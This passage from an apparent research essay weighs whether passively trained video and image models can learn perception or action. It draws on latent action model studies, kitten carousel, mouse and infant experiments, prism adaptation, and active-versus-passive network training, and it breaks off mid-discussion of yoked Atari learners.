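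Yildirim and Paul had suggested that success at predicting text might give language models "instrumental knowledge" of tasks. Goddu and colleagues reply that the term normally refers to what people and animals learn about the results of their own actions.

Rafiee and Sutton apply the argument to video generators. They write that a generator may correctly continue a sequence of traffic lights but has nothing to fall back on when the light breaks down or someone needs to stop the traffic. A system that perceives by acting could intervene and explore, a difference they call "not one of accuracy but of kind".

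The argument is sound for the lights on the wall. As in worlds A and B, the same sequence could have many causes, and nobody in the example interferes with it. The argument is less convincing for recordings in general, because street videos show pedestrians pressing crossing buttons, police officers waving cars through a red light and engineers opening the control box. A generator trained on them has examples of what changes the sequence. Goddu and colleagues themselves trace the human idea of a cause to experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions", and video shows other people's actions.

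Another reason they give for denying that a model could learn this way is that a model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, with no aims of its own. That objection would apply equally to a model trained on its own actions, so it does not depend on the traffic light. Rafiee and Sutton's difference in kind still holds in a narrower form, because a generator cannot attempt a repair, however well it predicts what one would look like. This limits what the generator can do when it runs, but leaves open how much it has learned.

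An experiment with networks that learned passively but could later act helps separate these two limits. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, set up a task with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as high as it could. A network learned only to copy the expert's recorded moves.

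In training, D never influenced E, even through other variables. The network then acted for itself in episodes where the strongest influences on E ran through D. It experimented, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever move had led to the highest value or relying on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations missing from its training.

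Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model trained only to predict text. When given four worked examples of a similar task described in words, it could handle a kind of case missing from the examples, but only if the examples included explanations.

These results count strongly against the idea that passive training can never teach a system how to intervene, but they do not show that a recording can separate world A from world B. The training data contained the expert's moves and their results, and the network made the same kinds of moves at test, so its outputs were already connected to the variables. It also had to experiment then, because watching was not enough. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Ordinary video falls between strictly observational data and this training data, because it often shows people intervening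 but does not record their motor commands.

### Filling in the missing actions

Engineers who want robots to learn from web video have a practical reason to recover the actions behind what it shows. A latent action model infers a code for the change between two frames and treats it as a stand-in for the action. The Genie models, which generate playable worlds, use such codes.

Training uses pairs of successive frames. An inverse model receives both frames and outputs a short code, *z* = *g*(*o*, *o′*). A forward model receives the earlier frame and the code, and tries to rebuild the later frame, *ô′* = *f*(*o*, *z*). Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the loss

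*L* = E‖*ô′* − *o′*‖²,

which is the average squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the code only needs to carry what changed. The code is also too short to hold a whole picture in full detail. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, used 128 numbers for frames of 64 by 64 pixels, which contain 12,288 colour values.

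Developers then run the inverse model over a whole video collection to assign a code to every change. They train a policy to predict the code from the current frame alone, and a small decoder to turn codes into motor commands. Only training the decoder requires recordings that include the commands.

*CLAW* (2026), which introduces one such model, explains that an ordinary action-conditioned model learns P(*o′* | *o*, *a*), whereas a latent action model learns P(*o′* | *o*, *z*). Replacing *a* with *z* is reasonable if *z* represents the action, but the reconstruction loss has no term for an action or for anyone who performs one. An inverse model would give each shift the same code in both worlds A and B, although the code would stand for a pan in one and for moving scenery in the other. The inverse model also needs the later frame, so it can only classify a change that has already happened,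 whereas a perceiver who has mastered a contingency is ready for the change before she moves.

### How the background takes over the code

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what the loss rewards in a simple case. They avoid calling *z* a latent action, so as not to confuse it with the real one. Both of their networks are linear, meaning that they only multiply their inputs by matrices and add the results. Each frame is a list of numbers, and the next frame is *o′* = *o* + *q* + *ε*, where *q* is the change that the agent's action causes and *ε* is all other change. The code is *z* = *Co* + *Do′*, and the rebuilt frame is *ô′* = *Ao* + *Bz*. Substituting one into the other gives the error

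*ô′* − *o′* = (*A* + *BC* + *BD* − *I*)*o* + (*BD* − *I*)(*q* + *ε*),

where *I* is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, training can choose *A* so that the part containing *o* disappears. The loss is then

*L* = E‖(*BD* − *I*)(*q* + *ε*)‖².

Because the code is short, *BD* can preserve only a few directions of change, and the loss is smallest when these are the directions in which *q* + *ε* varies most. This is principal component analysis. The formula contains only the sum of the action's effects and everything else, so whether an effect gets into the code depends on how much it varies.

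Suppose, for example, that a frame consists of two numbers, the position of a robot's arm and the position of a tree behind it, and that the code is a single number. The arm's movements have a variance of 1, and the tree's swaying, which is independent of them, has a variance of 4. A code that tracks the arm leaves an average squared error of 4, because it doesn't capture the tree's movement. A code that tracks the tree leaves an error of only 1. Training therefore produces a code that tracks the tree, so the code that is supposed to represent the action carries no information about the arm. If the tree's variance were 0.25, the code would track the arm.

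Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight dimensions of action and eight of background motion. When the background's standard deviation was half that of the action's effects, the code captured the action first. When it was twice as large, the code captured the background first, and included some of it at every code length. Random noise spread evenly over the frame did little harm because it varies equally in every direction.

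Skilled demonstrators cause a different problem. If an expert's action is predictable from the current frame, the forward model can predict the action's effect without the code, so the code carries less information about the action. Zhang and colleagues suggest including more exploratory behaviour in the training data.

Real latent action models are not linear, but they have the same weakness. Fechner and colleagues tested LAPO, which many later models build on, on four tasks with simulated bodies. With plain backgrounds, a simple readout of LAPO's codes could not explain 30% of the variation in the true actions. With moving video backgrounds, a shifting camera and changing colours, it could not explain 51%. The score of a policy trained on the codes fell from 24% of the expert's to 8%.

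A code can also carry parts of the next picture. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for the linear case that, if the surroundings vary enough, the code with the lowest loss always contains information about the surroundings in the next frame. They also tested a larger model on pairs of videos in which different robot bodies made the same movements. They inferred a code from a frame of the original robot and a later frame of the substitute, then gave the forward model the code and the original frame. The model produced a picture of the substitute, so the code had carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement. The picture's match to the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in normal reconstruction, which is roughly five times the squared error. Its match to the substitute's next frame was only 1.9 decibels below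 what the model achieved on the substitute's own footage.

Garrido and colleagues found less of this copying. When they spliced unrelated clips together so that the scene changed abruptly, the prediction error at least doubled for every type of code they tried. The error would not have jumped like this if the codes had copied the next frame. The difference may be because their training video was more varied and they limited what the codes could hold.

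The form of the code also affects the results. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why codes chosen from a fixed list work well in practice. But in Garrido and colleagues' experiments with web videos, such codes reproduced a man entering a room as a blob, while continuous codes reproduced him clearly.

### Repairs and the information they add

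The most direct fix is to label some of the data with the true actions. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labeling 1% of the data was enough to make the code follow the action despite strong background motion. Fechner and colleagues avoid action labels by counting only the errors on the agent's own pixels, so tracking the background does not reduce the counted error. With the moving backgrounds, the readout missed 23% of the variation in the actions, and the policy reached 36% of the expert's score, compared with 57% for a rival method trained on 128,000 action labels. An existing segmentation program finds the agent's pixels, but it needs a box drawn around the agent in the first frame to provide the distinction between self and surroundings that the video left open.

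Lee and colleagues explain why several other fixes work. One makes the model predict the next frame against one background using a code inferred against another. Another trains the code to predict something that depends little on the background, such as the true action. Both push the model towards codes that stay the same when only the background differs.

In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) learn the codes without action labels or masks. Their model compresses each frame into a small summary and infers the code from two summaries. It also learns to identify which of several nearby frames in the same video a summary came from. The background and the robot's colour help little with this because they look much the same in all of these frames, but the robot's pose usually differs. The researchers froze either the agent's motion or the background's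 and measured how much the code responded. The table gives averages over four simulated tasks with moving backgrounds. The scores are for policies trained on the codes, first with a decoder trained on all available action labels and then with one trained on only 32 labelled runs.

| Method | Extra information used to learn the codes | Background's share of the code's response | Score, all labels | Score, 32 labelled runs |
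|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LAOM, which predicts learned features instead of pixels | None | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Fechner and colleagues | Mask over the agent | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Xie and colleagues | Features from an existing vision model | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| LAOM with action labels | 128,000 labels | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

So a model can learn useful codes for an agent's movements without anyone pointing out the agent. This is an advance on the earlier methods, and it weakens the claim that the self must always come from a label. But the method assumes that the agent's pose distinguishes one moment from the next better than anything else in view. That is reasonable for footage of one robot at work, but it doesn't determine which person is the agent in a video of two people walking. When Garrido and colleagues applied a code from a clip of a man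 walking to a scene with two people, the person who moved was the one closest to the man's place in the picture.

Lee and colleagues note that codes learned from first-person video tend to follow the camera's motion instead of the physical changes that matter for handling objects. To someone training a robot arm, this is noise to remove. On the sensorimotor account, however, the motion of a head-mounted camera is the wearer's own movement, and the shifts it causes in the image follow the apparatus-related laws that a seeing system must master. Whether those shifts count as noise or action depends on which body the developers intend the model to control, and the video does not contain that information.

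## Animals and people who see changes they did not produce

Someone watching a recording sees changes she did not cause. Experimenters can put animals and people in a similar position by carrying them about or controlling what they see. The results bear on two claims. The first is that a perceiver must move to acquire vision, which would be a problem for models that are passive in training. The second is that a perceiver who already has vision must move to use it, which would be a problem for models that are passive in use. Most of the animal experiments concern acquiring vision, while the experiments on adults concern using or readjusting it.

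### The kitten carousel

*Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) describes the most famous of these experiments. Ten pairs of kittens, most of them raised in the dark, spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls, one pair at a time. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around the drum. The other sat in a carriage at the opposite end of a pivoting bar. When the active kitten walked or turned, the apparatus moved the carriage in the same way, so both kittens saw nearly the same changes. Researchers call this a yoked design because the passive subject receives the stimulation that the active one produces.

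Most pairs spent between 9 and 63 hours in the apparatus, depending on how soon the active kitten began to respond normally, but two passive kittens spent 126 hours. Held and Hein used three tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws before contact, and moved an object quickly towards its face to see whether it would blink. They also placed it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one side and far below the other. The kitten stands on a board across the middle and can step down on either side.

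The active kittens stretched out their paws, blinked, and stepped down on the shallow side of the cliff 12 times out of 12. The passive kittens failed the paw and blink tests, and their choices on the cliff were close to chance. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally too.

The passive kittens' pupils responded to light, and their eyes followed moving objects. The kittens could also move their heads and legs inside the carriage, but their steps did not match what they saw, because the scene moved when the other kitten walked. Popular accounts often exaggerate the experiment's result. Gizmodo's *The seriously creepy "two-kitten experiment"*, for example, says the scientists made kittens "essentially sightless".

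Held and Hein concluded that kittens need visual feedback from their own movement to develop visually guided behaviour. They did not test whether the passive kittens could tell shapes or objects apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about the kind of recognition that image classifiers perform. The passive kittens recovered quickly, which makes lasting damage to their eyes or brain unlikely. But their recovery doesn't show that they had already learned to see depth while in the carriage, since one active kitten had needed only 9 hours to learn from scratch.

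### Guidance learned one eye at a time

Hein, Held and Gower (1970) tested whether the passive kittens had seen the cliff but had learned in the carriage not to act on what they saw. Each kitten in the new study saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while the apparatus carried it. It later passed the paw and cliff tests when using the eye that had been open during walking, and failed both when using the other eye. A general reluctance to act on sight would have affected both eyes.

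In another of their experiments, kittens first rode passively and then moved actively for a few hours a day. They needed more hours of active movement to acquire the paw response than kittens that had always moved themselves, so passive exposure seems to have set them back. One possible reason is that their legs had moved while the scene changed for unrelated reasons, and they had to unlearn a false lesson about how the two are related.

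Kittens can also lack visual guidance for only one kind of movement. Hein and Held (1967) raised kittens that could not see their own paws. These kittens could use sight to walk around, and they stretched out a leg towards an approaching surface, but they could not aim it. Kittens therefore seem to learn many separate links between sight and movement. A sensorimotor theorist may reply that seeing consists of such links, but would then have to grant that the passive kittens, whose eyes followed moving objects, saw at least in part.

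Hein (1980), in *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, studied eye movements instead of walking. In five kittens raised in the dark, he cut the nerves that move one eye and sewed the other eye shut. The kittens then walked freely in a normal lit laboratory. For 12 weeks they kept bumping into obstacles, and failed to step across a gap onto a platform unless the platform was straight ahead. In the thirteenth week the nerves started to reconnect and the eye began to move. A week later the kittens crossed the obstacle course quickly without a collision. In four other kittens, Hein cut the nerves in a place where they did not recover, and after a year these kittens still could not guide themselves by sight.

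The operation also blurs nearby objects, so Hein gave four kittens eye drops that produce a similar blur but leave the eye free to move. They learned to guide themselves within a week. He also found that some visual responses survived the operation, as they had in the carousel. The immobilised eye still responded to light and could trigger a kitten to stretch out its leg.

By contrast, kittens that had grown up in the light and could already guide themselves by sight continued to do so after Hein immobilised the eye they were using. He concluded that eye movements are critical for acquiring these behaviours but not necessary for carrying them out. This is some of the clearest evidence that acquiring vision has different requirements from using it, although the kittens could still turn their heads and so were not passive while using their vision.

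Hein's other results suggest that an eye's movement matters because of the information that comes with it. Kittens raised in the dark that walked about with both eyes open, one of them immobilised, could later guide themselves with the immobilised eye alone, so it had apparently benefited from the movement of the other. In a preliminary study of two kittens, Hein removed one eye and cut the nerve that carries signals from the muscles of the other. The remaining eye seemed to move normally, but after two weeks the kittens showed no visual guidance. The brain was still sending commands to the eye muscles, but the commands were apparently not enough without a signal of where the eye was pointing, though two animals are too few to settle this.

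### Whether the kittens were paying attention

Walk and colleagues (1988) asked whether kittens in a carriage stop paying attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch racing around a track, and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to distinguish the two sides of the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their interest did not. They concluded that the passive kittens' problem was probably a lack of attention, not a lack of self-produced movement.

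This is strong evidence that kittens can learn about depth without walking, but weaker evidence that they can do so without moving at all, because the kittens watching the cars often moved their heads, which produces motion parallax. The effects of attention and head movement are hard to separate, since a kitten that could not follow the cars would probably lose interest in them. Attention also explains Hein's results poorly. His kittens with an immobilised eye walked around freely for up to a year, and it is hard to believe that they never paid attention to the obstacles they kept hitting.

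"Active" means several things in these experiments. Researchers who study the sense of agency (the feeling of being the one who is acting) distinguish between starting a movement, controlling it while it is under way, and monitoring how it is going. The carriage prevented the kitten from starting or controlling its own travel, and probably reduced its monitoring as well. The toy cars restored monitoring but gave the kitten no control over where it went.

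Monitoring is the hardest of the three for an experimenter to check. In one experiment on reaching towards sounds, an experimenter used a sling to move the arms of blindfolded participants. One participant said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, while another had followed every movement of his arm closely. The experimenters generally could not see such differences. These undetected differences may be one reason why passive subjects vary so much and other laboratories have had trouble repeating the results.

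### Mice in a yoked corridor

More recent experiments on mice show how a lack of control over what they see affects the brain. Attinger (2018), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex for Visual Flow*, reports experiments he did with Bo Wang and Georg Keller, first published in 2017. They raised mice in the dark except for six two-hour sessions in a virtual corridor. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head fixed, surrounded by a screen. The mice trained in pairs, and one mouse's running controlled how fast the walls moved past both of them. The other mouse, called the yoked mouse, could run freely, but its running did not affect what it saw.

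The researchers then recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Both groups now ran through a corridor that responded to their own movement, and the researchers froze the walls for one second at random moments. In mice that had controlled what they saw during training, 38.3% of the recorded excitatory neurons responded to this mismatch between running and seeing, compared with 20.2% in yoked mice.

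When the researchers replayed the same freeze to mice that were standing still, the neurons of the first group showed almost no average response. These neurons had responded to the conflict between the freeze and the mice's running. The yoked mice's neurons responded about equally whether the mice were running or standing still, as if to a purely visual event. Widmer et al. (2022) describe mismatch responses as absent in mice raised without this coupling. This slightly overstates the result, because a fifth of the neurons did respond, although their responses depended only weakly on running.

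Attinger explains the difference with a simple model. A neuron's input is roughly

*I* = *αR* + *βV*,

where *R* is running speed and *V* is the speed at which the walls go past. The weight *α* is positive, so running excites the neuron, and *β* is negative, so visual motion inhibits it. If the corridor responds to the mouse, *V* equals *R* (in suitable units), and the two terms cancel when *β* = −*α*. When the walls freeze, *V* falls to zero and the neuron receives the full *αR*. For a yoked mouse, *V* varies independently of *R*, so no choice of weights makes the terms cancel and experience gives the brain nothing to balance. The model accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the neurons' activity, though this was at least twice as much as running or visual motion explained alone.

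The yoked mice responded normally when they started to run and when the walls started to move. Their cortex had both signals but had not learned how one predicts the other. This is close to the distinction between reafference and exafference, and it suggests a brain can acquire visual responses from motion it does not control without learning which motion is its own. Inactivity cannot explain the result, because both groups ran about equally. The deficit was temporary, as the two groups' responses became similar within days after the mice began to live with normal light and movement. Other yoked mice learned to steer through a virtual environment in six one-hour sessions.

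### Infants in a moving chair

Human infants can tell some of their own motion from the motion of objects before they can crawl. *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants* (Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke, 1987) reports an experiment with 32 infants aged about 16 weeks. Each infant looked at a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block while an experimenter moved the infant's chair from side to side. For half of the infants, the rod stayed still, so its image shifted as the chair moved. For the others, a hidden bar connected the rod to the chair, so the rod moved but kept the same position relative to the infant.

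Earlier studies had found that infants look longer at moving objects than at still ones. In this experiment, they looked at the stationary rod for an average of 5.8 seconds per trial while they got used to it, and at the moving rod for 12.8 seconds. Looking time therefore followed the rod's real motion rather than its motion relative to the infant.

Kellman and colleagues then removed the block and showed each infant a complete rod and a rod with a gap in the middle. Of the 16 infants who had seen the rod really move, 14 looked longer at the broken one, which suggests they had taken the hidden rod to be whole and were surprised by the gap. Only 8 of the 16 who had seen the stationary rod looked longer at the broken one. The infants seem to have used real motion, not just any shift in the image, to work out which parts belonged together.

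The motion of the chair was exafferent, since the infants had issued no command to move it, yet they did not respond as if the stationary rod were moving. That is good evidence against the idea that a perceiver can only recognise its own motion by comparing what it sees with its motor commands. The comparison with a video model is less direct, because the infants could move their eyes, had four months of experience of moving and being carried, and may have sensed the chair's motion through their sense of balance. Kellman and colleagues think the infants more likely relied on visual information, but do not rule out balance.

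Developmental psychologists have found that soon after infants learn to crawl, usually at about seven months, they get better at seeing three-dimensional shape from motion parallax and begin to fear heights. But Karen Adolph found that infants who have learned to avoid a risky drop while crawling do not automatically avoid it when they start to walk. As with the kittens, infants' ability to guide a movement by sight seems to depend on practice with that movement, whereas they begin to tell their own motion from that of objects earlier.

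### Adults who wear prisms

Adults who put on prism spectacles have to readjust vision they already have. If the prisms shift the view sideways, people at first miss what they reach for. With practice they correct the error, and when they take the prisms off they miss in the opposite direction for a while. Held argued that this adaptation depends on comparing one's own motor commands with the sensory changes that follow.

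Held and Hein (1958) had people look at one of their hands through a prism. They either moved the hand themselves, let an experimenter move it, or kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves adapted. Held and Bossom (1961) found the same difference between prism wearers who walked around and those pushed in a wheelchair. Held and Mikaelian (1964) then let people propel the wheelchair with their own arms, and these people did not adapt either. Since they had initiated and controlled their travel, Held and Mikaelian concluded that adaptation requires feedback from the movement that needs correcting, in this case walking.

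Other laboratories often failed to find such differences. Several studies in the 1960s found that people adapted about as well when someone else moved them, and Howard, Craske and Templeton (1965) found adaptation without any movement. One of Held's most important results came from an experiment with Rekosh (1963), in which people wore prisms that make straight lines look curved while they explored a scene of random spots, which contained no lines to show them the error. People who walked through the scene changed their judgement of what counted as straight much more than people who rode through it on a cart. Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979), in *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, repeated part of this experiment with the prisms in two orientations and found no such effect in either. They suggested that the strength of the prisms' effect and the demands on attention needed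 more study, but also that researchers might have to reconsider the evidence for motor processes in perception altogether.

A rival explanation of prism adaptation doesn't involve motor commands. Someone who looks at her hand through a prism sees it in one place and feels it in another. To adapt, she would only need to remove this discrepancy, which is the same whether she moves the hand or somebody else does. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that self-produced movement helps adaptation but isn't essential for it.

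The failed replications weaken a popular argument for the sensorimotor account. Noë's example of the man in distorting spectacles suggests that vision suffers when the familiar laws linking movement to what we see no longer hold. But if people can recover without moving themselves, information about the new laws may be enough for recovery, at least in adults with long experience of the old ones.

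### One pattern of motion, two percepts

Research on depth gives better evidence that action affects what an adult sees at the time. The motion in an image is often ambiguous. Suppose an object turns slightly, and the viewer is far enough away for perspective to be negligible. A point on the object moves across the image at a speed

*v* = *ωz*,

where *ω* is the rate at which the object turns relative to the viewer's line of sight and *z* is how far the point lies in front of or behind the axis of the turn. Reversing the signs of both *ω* and *z* leaves *v* the same. The image therefore fits two objects, one sloping away to the left and one to the right, that turn in opposite directions.

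A viewer's own movement gives her a reason to choose between the two readings of the image. Suppose she moves her head so that a stationary object would turn by 10 degrees relative to her line of sight. The image could show a stationary object, or one that slopes the opposite way and has itself turned by 20 degrees. If she knows how she moved and assumes that most things stay still, she should see the stationary object.

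Wexler (2003), in *Voluntary head movement and allocentric perception of space*, compared people who moved their heads voluntarily with people who were moved in a similar way. In another condition, people moved themselves by turning the wheels of a wheelchair. The same image motion looked different depending on the condition. People who moved their own heads were more likely to judge an object's motion relative to the surrounding space, while those who were moved tended to judge it relative to themselves. The wheelchair also gave a different result from head movement, although both were voluntary. Wexler concluded that the details of the motor command matter, not just whether the person issued one.

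This supports the sensorimotor account on an important point, because the motor command affects perception even in adults and when the image stays the same. It changes which of several possible scenes people tend to see. People who were moved passively still saw objects in motion and in depth. In these experiments, then, action has a contextual role, and the claim that it is constitutive of perception would need other support.

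### Watching a film

Watching a film seems to be an everyday counterexample to the sensorimotor account. When the camera travels down a street, the viewer sees a street, although she did not choose the route and stays in her seat. If seeing required control over every change in view, nobody could see what a film shows.

The sensorimotor theorist can point out that the viewer is still moving her eyes. Ahissar and Assa's *Perception as a closed-loop convergence process* shows a recording of one person's gaze moving over a still image on a computer screen for 60 seconds. The eye jumps, then drifts slowly at each stop. Nothing suggests that these movements stop when the image is a film. The apparatus-related contingencies therefore still hold, since every glance to one side shifts the picture across the retina. Many object-related contingencies do not hold for the things in the film, however,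 because the viewer cannot, for example, see what is behind an actor by leaning sideways.

A film viewer recognises an actor as a solid body even though she cannot control the viewpoint, presumably in part because she has spent her life moving around solid bodies. This is good evidence that someone with that experience can see a depicted scene without controlling the viewpoint. It is not evidence that she could have learned to see by watching films, because nobody has grown up with only films to look at. A sensorimotor theorist might add that she mainly perceives a flat screen and sees the depicted scene only in a reduced sense. This would preserve the theory, but it needs some independent measure of how reduced her seeing is.

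Ahissar and Assa hypothesise that perception is a loop that runs through the brain, the sense organ and the object, with no beginning or end. They propose testing this by paralysing a sense organ while keeping the flow of sensory information the same. Paralysis should impair perception if they are right, but make no difference if perception is a one-way process that starts at the sense organ. Hein's light-reared kittens could guide themselves with a paralysed eye, but this does not settle the question, because they could still point the eye by turning their heads, which kept the loop through the world closed.

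Ahissar and Assa also accept that people can sort pictures into categories after seeing them for a few tens of milliseconds, which they consider compatible with both hypotheses. They compare flashing a picture at a motionless eye to lightning at night, a natural but unusual way to see. Many image models receive pictures only in this way.

### A network with no movement at all

None of the passive subjects in these experiments was as passive as an image classifier. The table shows what they could still do.

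| Subject | Initiates and controls the change of viewpoint | Monitors what happens | Movement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten in the carriage | No | Perhaps poorly | Eyes, head and legs |
| Kitten watching toy cars | No | Yes | Eyes and head |
| Yoked mouse | No | Unknown | Eyes and legs |
| Infant in the moving chair | No | Yes | Eyes, limbs and slight head movements |
| Adult propelling a wheelchair | Yes, with the arms | Yes | Everything except walking |
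| Film viewer | No | Yes | Eyes, head and body |
| Image classifier in training | No | Only through the training program, which measures errors | None |

A network that cannot move will not necessarily do worse than the kitten in the carriage. The kitten could still move its legs, but those movements had no consistent relation to what it saw, which may be why passive riding slowed its later learning. A network that issues no commands cannot learn a false relation between commands and images. If it were later able to move, it would have to learn from scratch how its movements affect its input, which may be easier than unlearning a false relation.

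The carousel experiment's relevance to machines also depends on why the passive kittens failed. If they lost interest, the result gives little reason to doubt passive training. A network cannot lose interest, because the training program adjusts its weights for every batch of pictures, whether or not they are interesting. If the kittens failed because nothing linked their steps to what they saw, the result is more relevant, because a passive network also lacks that link. The work on mice supports this second explanation for signals that compare movement with vision, but Walk and colleagues' work on kittens supports the first for learning to see depth.

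The animals' deficits were mostly in using sight to guide movement, and a network without a body has no movement to guide. The closest prediction for machines is that a network trained only on recordings would control a camera or a robot badly at first, then improve quickly once its commands affected what it saw. The kittens recovered within 48 hours and the mice within days. Garrido and colleagues' video model fits this pattern, since it needed only a small additional network, trained on robot recordings, before it could plan with real commands. But the animals' brains had been controlling eyes and limbs all along, so we can't infer from their recovery how quickly a network without any such history would learn.

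Hein's still eye is perhaps the most useful comparison. It never moved during the kitten's visual experience, yet the kitten learned to guide itself with that eye if the other eye was open and moving at the same time. So an image sensor that does not move can contribute to learning visual guidance, provided that the brain gets information about movement from elsewhere. A developer might give a network such information by recording the camera's position with each frame. But the kitten's information came from its own movements, and the experiment does not show that a record of someone else's movements would be enough.

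The evidence from adults is harder to apply to passive models. People moved by others, film viewers and people who glimpse a picture for a fraction of a second all see a great deal, so seeing does not require control over the viewpoint at every moment. But all of them had long experience of looking around for themselves. A closer machine equivalent would be a network that learned by moving a camera and later received only stored photographs. If it kept its abilities, the adult cases would give some reason to say that it still perceived, but they give no similar reason for a network that has never moved anything.

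## Machines trained with and without control over their input

An experimenter can match two networks far more closely than Held and Hein could match two kittens. Both networks can receive the same pictures in the same order, and there is no loss of interest to account for. Isolating the effect of control is still hard, because a network that controls its input usually also receives different pictures from a passive one, may have a record of the movements that produced them, and makes mistakes that affect which pictures it receives next.

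### A robot in the carousel

Suzuki, Floreano and Di Paolo first reported a robot version of the carousel in 2005, and describe it in *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots*. They simulated a wheeled robot with a swivelling camera, and used artificial evolution to produce controllers that could drive it around a walled space without collisions. Each controller's visual input was only a 5-by-5 grid of grey values, which fed five internal units. The weights of the connections from the grid to these units started at random values in every trial and changed as the robot moved, under a rule that pushed them towards the principal components of the images.

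In the active condition, the controller drove the robot for up to 400 steps, or about two minutes. In four passive conditions, the wheels turned at fixed speeds, so the robot spun on the spot or went round in small circles, though the controller could still move the camera. The researchers then froze the visual connections and let every robot drive itself. Robots from the active condition drove significantly better. The visual connections did not differ measurably between conditions, but switching off three of the five units improved the driving of robots from the passive conditions. Those units had probably learned features that interfered with driving.

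The passive robots saw different pictures from the active robot, so this was not a yoked design. Suzuki and colleagues therefore claim only that movement affects visual development by affecting the input. They distinguish this from the stronger thesis that a system must also register its own movement, and would develop less well without doing so, even if the input were identical. Their robot could not have supported the stronger thesis, because its learning rule used only the visual input. A passive robot that started with the active robot's connections and received the same visual input would have ended up with the same connections.

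### Movement as a training signal

In *Learning to See by Moving*, Agrawal, Carreira and Malik (2015) trained a network on footage from a car in city streets, along with instrument logs of how the car moved. From two nearby frames, the network had to estimate how far the camera had moved forwards and sideways and how far it had turned. This requires finding the same things in both frames, which the researchers expected to produce features useful for other tasks.

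They compared this network with two others. One learned from the same footage without the record of movement, by giving similar codes to frames close in time. The other learned to name objects in 20,000 labelled photographs, roughly the number of frames in the footage. They then trained simple classifiers on each network's features to sort photographs into 397 kinds of scene, using 20 examples of each.

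| Training | Accuracy from the fifth layer | Accuracy from the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Car footage with the record of movement | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Car footage alone | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| 20,000 labelled photographs | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| 1 million labelled photographs | 33.3% | 37.6% |

The record of movement made a large difference to the fifth layer but hardly any to the best result. It helped a little with naming objects. After further training on 20 photographs per category, the network that had learned from movement included the right name in its top five guesses 15.8% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the network that had learned from the footage alone. The gain was clearer in a more spatial task, finding the same point (such as a wing tip) on two objects of the same kind. On this task, the network that had learned from movement outperformed one trained on 100,000 labelled photographs.

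Human drivers decided where the car went, so this experiment tested the effect of an action variable, not of control over the input. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their data were collected passively, and suggest letting the system choose how to explore. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015), a similar project, criticises "disembodied" image collections for leaving out the physical context in which someone saw the scene.

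Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2024), in *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects*, apply the idea to handling objects. They start from an experiment in which people who turned unfamiliar objects themselves later recognised them better than people who watched recordings of the same turns. They suggest that the first group did better because they knew which action had produced each view. When a teapot's spout faces the viewer, turning it by 180 degrees reveals the handle. This is true of most teapots, but someone who has only the two views cannot tell that half a turn connects them.

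Their network learned from pairs of views of the same object. It was trained to give the two views similar codes, and to match a code for the pair with a code for the action (the turn or camera movement) that connected them. On a small set of videos in which a camera moves around everyday objects, it named the kind of object correctly 42.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% when the researchers left out the action. After training on the full set of videos, including the action also made the features transfer slightly better to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs (44.3% against 42.4%).

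The experiments on kittens left open whether a record of someone else's movements could help a learner. Such a record evidently helps networks, although the gains in recognition are small. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) gives a further hint that the record adds something to the images. In a robot counting task, a model that received motor signals as well as images reached 96.8% accuracy with a tenth of the training data, well ahead of models that received only images. Giving a vision-only model a sequence of images instead of a single one made almost no difference to how it learned. But if the robot makes one movement per object, its motor signals would also reveal the number of objects.

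### Two learners, one driver

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came much closer to a yoked design. They trained pairs of networks to play Atari games. The active network chose the moves, and both networks learned from the resulting pictures, moves and scores, in the same batches and order. The passive network played only during tests. Across 57 games, it generally did much worse than the active network, although the same data had been enough for the active network to learn.

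Each network estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future score it can expect after making move *a* in situation *s*. When it plays, it usually picks the move with the highest estimate. After each recorded move, training shifts the estimate towards

*r* + *γQ̄*(*s′*, *a′*),

where *r* is the score just earned, *s′* is the next situation, *a′* is the move that looks best there, *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later scores, and *Q̄* is a slightly older copy of the network. Only the move that the active network made gets a direct correction.

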